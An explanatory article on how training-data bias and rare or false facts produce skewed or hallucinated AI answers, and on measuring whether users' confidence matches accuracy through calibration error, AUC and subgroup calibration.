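# Bias from training data in AI answers, and how organisations can check that users' confidence matches accuracy

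## What are training-data bias and calibrated confidence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models learn from examples and tend to repeat the faults in them. Training-data bias is a systematic error or difference in treatment that a model learns from its training text, images or records, and that affects a particular group or topic, or leans in a particular direction. A user has calibrated confidence if her trust in a system matches its accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers she considers 80% likely to be right are right. Bias concentrates a system's errors in particular areas, so a user who knows only the average accuracy cannot tell where errors are more likely.

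### How models learn from data

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learns in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred independent experts, sets out the sequence. Developers collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and often try to improve the balance of topics and sources. Then comes pre-training. The model receives the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections inside it, so that the actual token would score a little higher. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate such models, describes the aim as maximising the probability of each token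 given the text before it. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, that means raising

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The training formula has no term for truth, so it trains a model to reproduce a common false sentence just as much as an equally common true one.

After weeks or months of this, the developers have a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the others. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, they also reward answers that a program can verify. Bias can enter through the data added in these steps as well, because the people who write the examples and judge the outputs have habits and opinions.

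Many systems that help decide about people are classifiers, which learn from labelled records to sort cases into categories or give each case a score. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes how developers choose a population, the features to record about each case, and the label to predict. For a bank, the features might be income and debts, and the label whether the borrower repaid. Training searches for the rule with the smallest average error over the records, and the developers then test that rule on records they held back. A rule can be quite wrong about a group that makes up 5% of the records and still have a small average error.

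### Four faults in the data

Suresh and Guttag argue that "biased data", the usual explanation when a system treats a group badly, covers too many different problems to help anyone fix one of them. They give the example of two imaginary engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she adds pictures of women. The other has built a tool that predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. The tool marks women down, and adding many more women's records does not change this.

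The smile detector's problem was unequal representation, which means that its training data had too few examples of some part of the world. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, has the same problem on a larger scale. About 45% of its pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it do worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom in a photograph from Pakistan or India. Similarly, language models tend to perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data.

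The hiring tool learned from past unfair decisions. Every record the engineer added had the same biased ratings, so the extra data only reinforced the bias. Accurate records can cause similar problems. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Whether an image search for "CEO" should match that figure is a question about values, which better measurement will not settle.

A third fault is using a poor proxy for what the developers want to measure. Nobody can record every crime, so tools for predicting crime use arrests instead. Where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, the same amount of crime produces more arrests, and a model trained on arrests will overestimate the risk that residents pose. Painkiller prescriptions are a similarly unreliable measure of pain if doctors take some patients' complaints less seriously than others'. Suresh and Guttag also put the hiring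 ratings in this category, because a rating is a proxy for ability. The categories overlap, and one data set can have several faults.

Finally, training data can be false. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2022) lists "wrong data" among the causes of bias in AI systems. If a popular health website gives the wrong maximum dose for a drug and two hundred other sites copy the figure, a language model trained on those pages will tend to repeat the wrong dose to everyone who asks. This error counts as bias because it is consistently in one direction on one topic, even if no group of people fares worse than another.

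Bias differs from random error because it pushes results in a consistent direction. Random errors vary in direction and cancel out over many occasions, as NIST explains, but bias does not. A tool that suggests salaries and is always off by £3,000, too high as often as too low, is imprecise. A tool that suggests £3,000 too little for women and the right amount for men is biased, even though its average error is only half as large if half the candidates are women.

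The distinction also determines whether more data will help. Suresh and Guttag note that if the measurements contain only random noise, a model with enough of them learns the same parameters as it would from clean measurements. If the errors differ from group to group, the model may not learn those parameters, however many records the developers add.

### Confidence, and what users do with it

User confidence is the probability a person assigns to an answer being correct. Model confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, either internally or in words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measure internal confidence directly. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the researchers rescale the four so that they sum to one.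 Users normally don't see these probabilities and judge the answer by the model's written explanation. In a toy example the researchers use to illustrate their method, the model's confidence in a wrong answer is 46% and the user's is 95%.

A user's beliefs and behaviour can also differ. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of AI-assisted decisions, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the observable behaviour of accepting or rejecting advice. Someone may have a low opinion of a system and still have to use it. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to research on automation by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of "misuse" and "disuse" in 1997.

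Some researchers define overreliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a user starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. This excludes users who start with a wrong answer and accept different wrong advice, so overreliance rates from different studies may not be comparable.

### Calibration and discrimination

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a paper on how well people judge their own judgements, explain calibration with a weather forecaster. If she puts the chance of rain at 60%, and in the long run it rains on 60% of those days, she is well calibrated. The same test works for a person judging AI answers. Sort the answers into bins according to the confidence the user gave them, and in each bin compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is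 the weighted average of the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ and $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. The weights keep a bin of three answers from counting as much as a bin of three hundred. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason researchers prefer this measure to a plain sum of the gaps.

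Imagine a user who rates 100 answers as follows.

| Her confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 points |
| 75% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0 points |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points |

Her calibration error is 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.05, or five points. Her average confidence (79%) and overall accuracy (76%) differ by only three points, because she is too cautious about the doubtful answers and too sure of some others, and these errors partly cancel. The formula prevents this by using the absolute value of each gap but, as Steyvers and colleagues point out, the result then does not show the direction of the error. It also depends on where the bins are divided.

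Calibration alone will not tell a user which answers to doubt. For that she needs discrimination, which here means how well her confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones and has nothing to do with the unequal treatment of people. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one carried the higher confidence. AUC is how often you would win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and a value of 1 means that every correct answer ranked above every incorrect one. With $N_+$ correct answers, $N_-$ incorrect ones, and ties counting as half a win (the common convention),

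$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_+ N_-}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+}\sum_{j=1}^{N_-}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(c_i = c_j)\Bigr],$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in a correct answer, $c_j$ the confidence in an incorrect one, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The user in the table gave 76 correct and 24 incorrect answers their ratings, which makes 1,824 pairs. She wins 852 of them and ties 600, for an AUC of 0.63. Her calibration is decent and her discrimination rather weak.

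If a user reports 80% confidence in every answer from a system that is 80% accurate, all the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the calibration error is zero. Every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, so the AUC is 0.5. The user is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Constant confidence can even produce a lower calibration error than honest reporting. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who always reports one half has an error that shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate, while one who reports the true probability of every event has an error of at least one third.

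A high AUC can also occur with poor calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes someone who gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every incorrect one. The AUC is a perfect 1, but at 80% accuracy the calibration error is about 0.20, because the wrong answers all carry near-certainty. Real systems can show a similar pattern. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tested models on medical examination questions and case descriptions, Microsoft-Decision-1 reached an AUC of 0.811 with a calibration error of 0.331. The same tests show that underconfidence is a problem too. A rule that set aside any answer below 90% model confidence would have excluded 37 of GPT-6 Luna's answers in Spanish, only three of which were wrong.

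Poor calibration is easier to correct than confidence that does not vary with correctness. A user who learns that a source is wrong whenever it reports 99% confidence can use that score to identify wrong answers. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the user cannot reinterpret the score in this way, and Servajean and Servajean call it "entirely uninformative".

### A perfect average over two unequal halves

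Suppose a company's assistant answers 1,000 customer questions, half in English and half in Swahili. It gets 90% right in English and 70% right in Swahili, for which it had less training data. The supplier correctly reports an overall accuracy of 80%, so the staff assume each answer has an 80% chance of being right. The calibration error across all 1,000 questions is zero. Within each language it is ten percentage points, because the staff are underconfident about the English answers and overconfident about the Swahili ones. They expect 100 mistakes among the 500 Swahili answers, but there are 150.

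Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, analyse the same weakness in predictions about people. If a lender assigns every member of a community the community's average chance of repaying, its predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole but disadvantage reliable borrowers. Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within every subgroup in a large specified collection, including subgroups that overlap. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports the worst subgroup's calibration error alongside the overall error. For the assistant, the worst subgroup's error would be 0.10 and the overall error would be 0.

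The problem is usually harder to spot than it is with equal halves. Suresh and Guttag cite a facial analysis benchmark in which 4.4% of the images show dark-skinned women. If a system were 30 percentage points less accurate on those images than on the rest, its overall accuracy would be only 1.3 points lower than its accuracy on the rest. Someone who saw only the overall score would have no reason to trust the system less for some faces than for others.

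The staff in the example could judge answers better without any change to the assistant. If they knew the accuracy rate for each language, and were 90% confident in English answers and 70% confident in Swahili answers, their calibration error would be zero in both languages and their AUC would rise from 0.50 to 0.66.

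## How does a skew in the training data become a skew in the answers?

A language model learns a stereotype in the same way that it learns grammar or a fact: training moves its probabilities towards the words that actually come next. Suppose its corpus, the body of text it learns from, contains 100 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", and the next word is "she" in 70 of them and "he" in 30. If the model gives "she" the probability $p$ and "he" the rest, these sentences contribute

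$$70 \log p + 30 \log (1-p)$$

to the sum that training tries to raise. The expression is largest at $p = 0.7$, so training pushes the model towards that value. The same arithmetic teaches it that "the nurses" goes with "were" and that "the capital of France is" leads to "Paris".

Models also generalise from one passage to similar ones, so the themes of a corpus become part of how a model represents words. Mahran and Simbeck (2025) demonstrate this on a small scale in *GPT and Prejudice*. They trained a model only on 37 novels by ten women, from Fanny Burney to George Eliot, and then searched its internal activity for eleven themes such as marriage, class and duty. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that separates this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the model 665 short prompts, such as "His wife", and counted the features that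 responded selectively. They found 4 in the first of the model's eight layers and 147 in the seventh, and the most stable concerned gender and kinship. Because most of these features were weak detectors and the researchers had picked the themes in advance, the experiment illustrates the effect better than it measures it.

To compare a model with its corpus, researchers need a number for how strongly two words go together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

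$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

It is 0 for unrelated words, 1 for words that occur together twice as often as chance would predict, and −1 for words that occur together half as often as chance would predict.

### When the stereotypes appear

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked stereotypes across more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during or after training. To see when bias appears, they used OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of models with published checkpoints and training data. They gave each checkpoint pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length. The pairs came from two standard collections, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and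 StereoSet (2,106).

In the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion weights, the CrowS-Pairs score was 46.1% before training, 54.9% after 10,000 steps and 58.1% after 130,000. Pre-training lasted 1.9 million steps, so most of the rise came in the first 7% of them. The score was 59.7% at the end of pre-training and the same after all the post-training.

The untrained model scored 46.1% overall and only 20.7% on the pairs about religion, although a score of 50% is supposed to mean no preference. Differences in the wording of the sentences presumably explain the gap. The change from the untrained model's score is therefore more informative than the distance from 50%.

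The researchers then tested whether the models' preferences followed the word associations in the corpus. For each pair, they took the PMI of the group and the stereotyped word and subtracted the PMI of the group and the opposite word. If "Italy" and "lazy" had a PMI of 1, and "Italy" and "diligent" had a PMI of −1, the difference would be 2. They correlated this difference with the model's preference, after removing the effects of word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no positive correlation, but from training step 2,000 onwards the correlation was positive and statistically significant in both model families and on both collections. In OLMo 2, it persisted through post-training.

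The models' language skills were improving over the same steps. Across the pre-training checkpoints of the small OLMo 2 model, the CrowS-Pairs score had a correlation of 0.90 with skill at predicting the last word of a story passage. That correlation alone is weak evidence, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. But Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, also found that finished models with better language skills had higher bias scores, with a correlation of 0.75 among 16 standard models and 0.83 among nine small ones. This fits the idea that a model picks up stereotypes along with everything else in the text. The evidence is still correlational, because Yahia and colleagues did not edit the word associations in a corpus and retrain a model to see whether its preferences changed to match.

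They did look at what post-training does inside a model, using activation patching. First they added noise to the word for the group ("Italy"), which disrupts the cue that triggers the stereotype. Then they restored the model's internal states one at a time and recorded which ones brought the original preference back. The same locations mattered before and after post-training in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. States copied from the pre-trained model into its post-trained version had much the same effect as the post-trained model's own, and so did states copied the other way. After post-training, the strength of the preferences changed modestly and in no consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

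### Different seeds and different data

Chance also affects what a model learns. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models trained on the same text with different seeds, the random numbers that set a model's starting weights and the order in which it receives the text. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.94 percentage points. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points, from 45.83% to 65.28%. The researchers conclude that an overall score can hide large differences on particular types of bias.

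Small samples could account for much of this contrast. Only 72 of the 1,677 pairs concern physical appearance, so 19.44 points amounts to 14 pairs. If each of those 72 results were random, with a 57% chance of favouring the stereotype, the scores would have a standard deviation of 5.8 points. The ten models' scores had a standard deviation of 5.9. The same calculation for all 1,677 pairs gives 1.2 points, which also matches the observed figure. Two models compared on 72 test items are likely to differ by several points through chance alone.

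The team compared 25 models, each with about a billion weights and trained for the same number of steps, but on different mixtures of text. The overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.00% to 59.75%, and the StereoSet scores from 59.35% to 63.68%. Removing text from the discussion site Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% in both collections, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. In another experiment, the team kept only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier had rated highest. This raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 2.4 points on either side of each score, so some of these changes may be noise.

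One filter did have a clear effect on one bias benchmark, CrowS-Pairs. When developers kept only the roughly 3% of a corpus that a classifier selected as educational text, the score was 52.00%, compared with 59.15% for the full corpus, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. On StereoSet, another bias benchmark, the same filter made a difference of only two points, which could be chance. An organisation therefore can't infer much about bias from a supplier's statement that it "filtered the training data for quality".

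All these results come from open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and mostly from tests in which a model compares two ready-made sentences. People normally ask a model to write something, and a skew can grow when the model writes.

### How 70% becomes 100%

Suppose a system translates sentences about 1,000 nurses from Turkish, which has one pronoun for both "he" and "she". 700 of the nurses are women, but the only clue to each nurse's gender is the occupation. Like the model above, the system has learned a probability of 70% for "she".

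If the system draws each pronoun at random according to its probabilities, it will write "she" about 700 times in 1,000, the same skew as in the corpus. But it will be right only about 580 times, because a random draw often gives a woman "he" or a man "she". If it always chooses the most likely word, it will write "she" all 1,000 times and be right 700 times. The second rule is more accurate on average, which is a good reason for a developer to prefer it, but it also changes who gets the wrong pronouns. Random drawing produces about 210 wrong pronouns for women and 210 for men, while always choosing the most likely word produces 300, all for men.

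Most systems allow something in between. A setting called temperature, $T$, raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales them to sum to one. For two words this gives

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the model writes "she" 70% of the time. This rises to 84% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.2. Lowering the temperature makes output more consistent, but it also exaggerates whatever majority the model has learned.

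There is evidence of such amplification in real models. Thaler and co-workers traced links between gender and occupation from a training corpus called Dolma into the first OLMo model, and the model's output was more skewed than the corpus (cited in Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*). The arithmetic above is one way this can happen, though a model may also learn an exaggerated association during training.

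### Training on a model's own output

Text written by AI systems ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train later models. In principle, each round can amplify the skew from the last. Suppose each new model learns only from its predecessor's output, written at a temperature of 0.7. The share of nurses called "she" would rise from 70% to 77% in the first generation, then to 85%, 92% and 97% over the next three. At a temperature of 0.9, it would reach 81% after five generations. The share would rise more slowly if the training data still included human text.

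In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on its own output over several rounds. They first trained it on 27,752 short biographies written by people, in equal numbers for each of 28 professions. The model then wrote synthetic biographies, which they used to train it in the next round. It either continued from the first 30 tokens of a real biography or wrote a new one after seeing three real examples. Each round of training either continued with the same model or went back to an earlier copy. They ran five rounds of each combination, at a temperature of 0.9.

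After every round the model read real biographies that it had not trained on, and chose between the person's actual profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession $c$ the researchers calculated how often the model was right about men and about women, and combined the differences as

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c=1}^{28}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{c,\text{men}} - \mathrm{acc}_{c,\text{women}}\bigr)^2}.$$

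The gap was 10.3 percentage points in the original model and 13.2 after the first training on human biographies. It then developed as follows.

| Later training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Continued openings, same model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued openings, earlier copy | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
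| New biographies, same model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| New biographies, earlier copy | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap rose in the first round of all four synthetic versions but not with human text alone. That comparison is the best evidence that the synthetic text, rather than repeated training itself, caused the increase.

When the same model kept training on its own continuations, its accuracy for male lawyers went from 21 points above that for female lawyers to 49 points above. The alternative answer for a lawyer was "paralegal". Its accuracy for male nurses went from 9 points below that for female nurses to 43 points below. These two professions account for about two-thirds of the net rise in the squared gaps, so the overall figure does not show that the gap widened in all 28 professions.

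Proskurina and colleagues argue that unequal treatment increases before the usual signs of decline appear. The first-round results support this. The gap in that version grew by 2.7 points, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, went from 42.1% to 42.0%. By the fourth round, when the gap was widest, the MMLU score had fallen to 33.8%. It also fell to 34.6% in the model trained only on human biographies, so the drop in MMLU scores came largely from repeated training on a narrow set of texts.

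In the version with new biographies and the same model, the gap ended almost where it had started. This was hardly an improvement in fairness, because accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72% and the MMLU score had dropped to 24.6%, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. A model that performs badly for everyone can have a small gap, which is a reason to read measures of unequal treatment together with accuracy.

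The experiment used one model with half a billion weights and one kind of text. Commercial developers filter their data and mix synthetic text with human text. Earlier work cited by Proskurina and colleagues found that keeping enough human text prevents or weakens model collapse, a general loss of quality. The risk of growing bias is real, but its size in commercial training is unknown.

### Data, training or output

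*Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) groups methods for reducing bias by the stage at which they are used. Developers can try filtering or rebalancing the data, penalising unfair results during training, steering the model's choice of words as it writes, or editing the finished text. Researchers disagree about which of these addresses the cause of the bias.

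Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective methods for reducing stereotypes must act during pre-training, because the stereotypes form then and later stages leave them largely intact. They didn't find such a method in their own data experiments, where changing the mixture of sources had inconsistent effects. But none of those changes targeted stereotypes directly. Removing Reddit, for example, removes some sentences about nurses, but the remaining ones may be just as skewed.

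Trhlik and colleagues tried more direct changes. Training a standard model of the older BERT type takes over 500 hours on a graphics processor, so they used a small related model that needs about 30. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed. In the nurse example, 70 sentences with "she" and 30 with "he" would become 100 of each. The added copies made the corpus 59% larger and clearly reduced the bias score. With longer training, the model's language skills came close to their usual level. As a control, the researchers duplicated the same number of random sentences, and the bias score fell only slightly.

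Trhlik and colleagues also deleted the 3.4% of sentences that classifiers had labelled as toxic or hateful. Bias fell considerably, and language skills declined slightly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences caused the same decline in language skills without the same drop in bias. When a larger language model rewrote the toxic sentences in milder words, bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting introduced that model's own biases. The controls make this stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models. But the tests again used pairs of sentences, and the researchers say the results need to be confirmed in larger models.

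Mechanically reversing genders in training text turns "she gave birth to a son" into "he gave birth to a son", and a model that trains on many such sentences learns odd things about the world. Parihar, Parde and Liu (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, note that this can damage a model's general language ability. They report that adding context to the reversed sentences and discarding the poor ones reduced bias in small models without that damage.

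Post-training is far cheaper than starting again with new data, and it changes what models write. Gadhia and colleagues collected 9,600 short stories about people in 15 occupations from successive versions of OLMo 3, a model with seven billion weights. The prompts did not state the person's gender. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times those in the pre-trained model after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. An increase of 3.14 times in the odds would raise the share of women in an occupation's stories from 50% to 76%, or from 10% to 26%.

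The stereotypes remained after this shift. Carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the models wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would predict, and each stage widened that gap. Post-training moved every occupation in the same direction but did not correct the differences between them.

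The cause of the increase is unclear. In the examples used for the first stage, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Some of the initial increase may come from differences in the prompts, because the pre-trained model continued an opening while the later versions followed an instruction. The increases between the later stages are also uncertain because the confidence intervals for those stages overlap.

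More favourable results for late intervention come from a different test, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which contains questions that invite a stereotype. In one example, a janitor and a scientist are talking about their careers, and the question is which of them failed classes at school. The right choice is "unknown" unless the text contains the answer. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), a model with additional fine-tuning chose "unknown" for 97% of the questions without an answer, the best result of the models compared. It was also right on 97% of the questions that did have an answer, so it had not just learned to choose "unknown" every time. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that a method that leaves users' prompts unchanged also reduced bias on the unanswerable questions, with little loss on the others.

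These findings are compatible with those of Yahia and colleagues, because a model can learn to reply "unknown" when a question offers that option and still associate janitors with failing at school. The association could then reappear in a task without that option, such as writing a story or ranking applicants. Trhlik and colleagues similarly argue that corrections to finished models often mask the biases that simple tests detect.

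How far this applies to the most capable commercial models is unclear. The experiments that followed bias from stage to stage used models with at most 13 billion weights, and companies that sell larger models rarely publish their training data or intermediate checkpoints. An organisation that buys a finished model can't change its pre-training. It can ask the supplier for bias results, but a good score on BBQ is weak evidence about a task such as shortlisting, where the system has to choose someone.

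## How do missing, rare or false data produce wrong answers?

A model that associates nurses with women learned this from its training text. It can learn some factual errors the same way, such as a wrong dose from a popular website. But often the false date, title or court case in an answer has never appeared anywhere before. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Hallucinations can result when a fact appears once or never in the training data, when the data repeats a falsehood, or when it contains little about a whole place or subject.

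### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, argue that pre-training produces such errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. A model can learn spelling and grammar from other examples because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it can learn one only from text that states it.

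A simple count gives an estimate of how much of this knowledge is missing. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 concern 40 famous people, with 20 statements each, and the other 200 concern 200 people who appear once each. The singleton rate is the share of statements whose subject appears exactly once:

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{200}{1000} = 20\%$$

The denominator of the singleton rate is the number of statements, not the number of people, so the rate here is 20% even though 83% of the people appear only once.

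Alan Turing's missing-mass estimator links this count to unseen facts. Of the 1,000 statements, 200 name a person who appears in none of the other 999. If a reader had read all but one statement, chosen at random, there would be a 20% chance that the last one named someone new to them. The chance is about the same for the next statement from the same source.

If someone asks a base model for people's birthdays, asking about each person as often as the source mentions them, about 20% of the questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never encountered. If the model always answers, it will guess one of 365 dates for each of these questions, and its error rate across all questions will be about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%. The rate will be higher if the model also fails to memorise some of the dates it encountered only once.

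Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an early form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 version adds questions and the reply "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of training statements and $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. With 100 million statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the second and third terms subtract only two percentage points, which leaves a minimum error rate of 18% minus $\delta$. With only 1,000 statements the third term is greater than 2, and the formula sets no minimum at all.

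The last term, $\delta$, is a weaker measure of miscalibration than the calibration error defined earlier. It compares the total probability the model gives to its favoured answers with how often those answers occur in the source. Pre-training makes $\delta$ small, because a model that gave its favoured answers too much probability could improve its training score by lowering that probability. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large because people rarely write that.

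The proof compares a model's errors when writing with its errors when judging statements. Imagine a test with equal numbers of true statements and random false ones. The model is taken to judge a statement true if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible false answers. A birthday has 364 false answers, so each makes up $1/(2 \times 364)$ of the test. If the model wrongly accepts one, it must also write that date with a probability of at least $1/364$, which is twice as much. Apart from small corrections, a model's error rate when writing is therefore at least double its error rate on this test. For unseen birthdays, the model does no better than a coin flip on the test, so nearly every date it writes is wrong.

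The theorem applies to arbitrary facts, which are random, independent of each other and written in only one way. It also assumes that the training text has no errors and that the questions resemble that text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains mistakes or the questions differ from it, as happens in practice. The theorem sets no minimum error rate for facts that follow from a rule, such as the sum of two numbers, or for facts that every corpus repeats, such as the capital of France.

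### Does rarity predict errors in practice?

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often facts were repeated. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The false share stayed below the singleton rate, which is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration rose too.

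Miao and Kearns then trained four older language models further on synthetic biographies, repeating some of the examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%, with little change in accuracy. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. They warn that a model may mention the repeated facts too often, which would be a new bias.

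The companies behind commercial models don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to estimate how often a fact appears in it. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) used citation counts for this in *Dreaming Up Authors*. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked who wrote them. The error rate was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones, and all eight disciplines showed the same trend.

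These figures count omitted authors as well as invented ones. If a paper has three authors and a model names two of them plus a stranger, the two lists contain four different names, of which one was omitted and one invented, so the error rate is 50%. The researchers also told the models to return only names, which discouraged answers such as "I don't know". Even so, the difference between famous and obscure papers is very large, and the typical paper is obscure. Half of the 1.9 million papers the researchers sampled from had seven citations or fewer.

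When Zhong and colleagues offered a choice of answers, the models could often recognise authors they had failed to name, so much of the problem was recall rather than missing knowledge. The singleton rate doesn't account for this, and the theory already had difficulty explaining errors in references. Publishers, authors and libraries repeat a paper's details in many places, so few references should be singletons, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

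One recent result goes against the frequency explanation. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a medical concept occurs in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models invented a code for it instead of giving the correct one. But the summaries are only a rough guide to training data, because a condition can be common in hospitals while its numerical code is rare online.

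### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

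A penalty for errors would change this. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p - 3(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 75%. The researchers want existing tests to state such a penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust to it.

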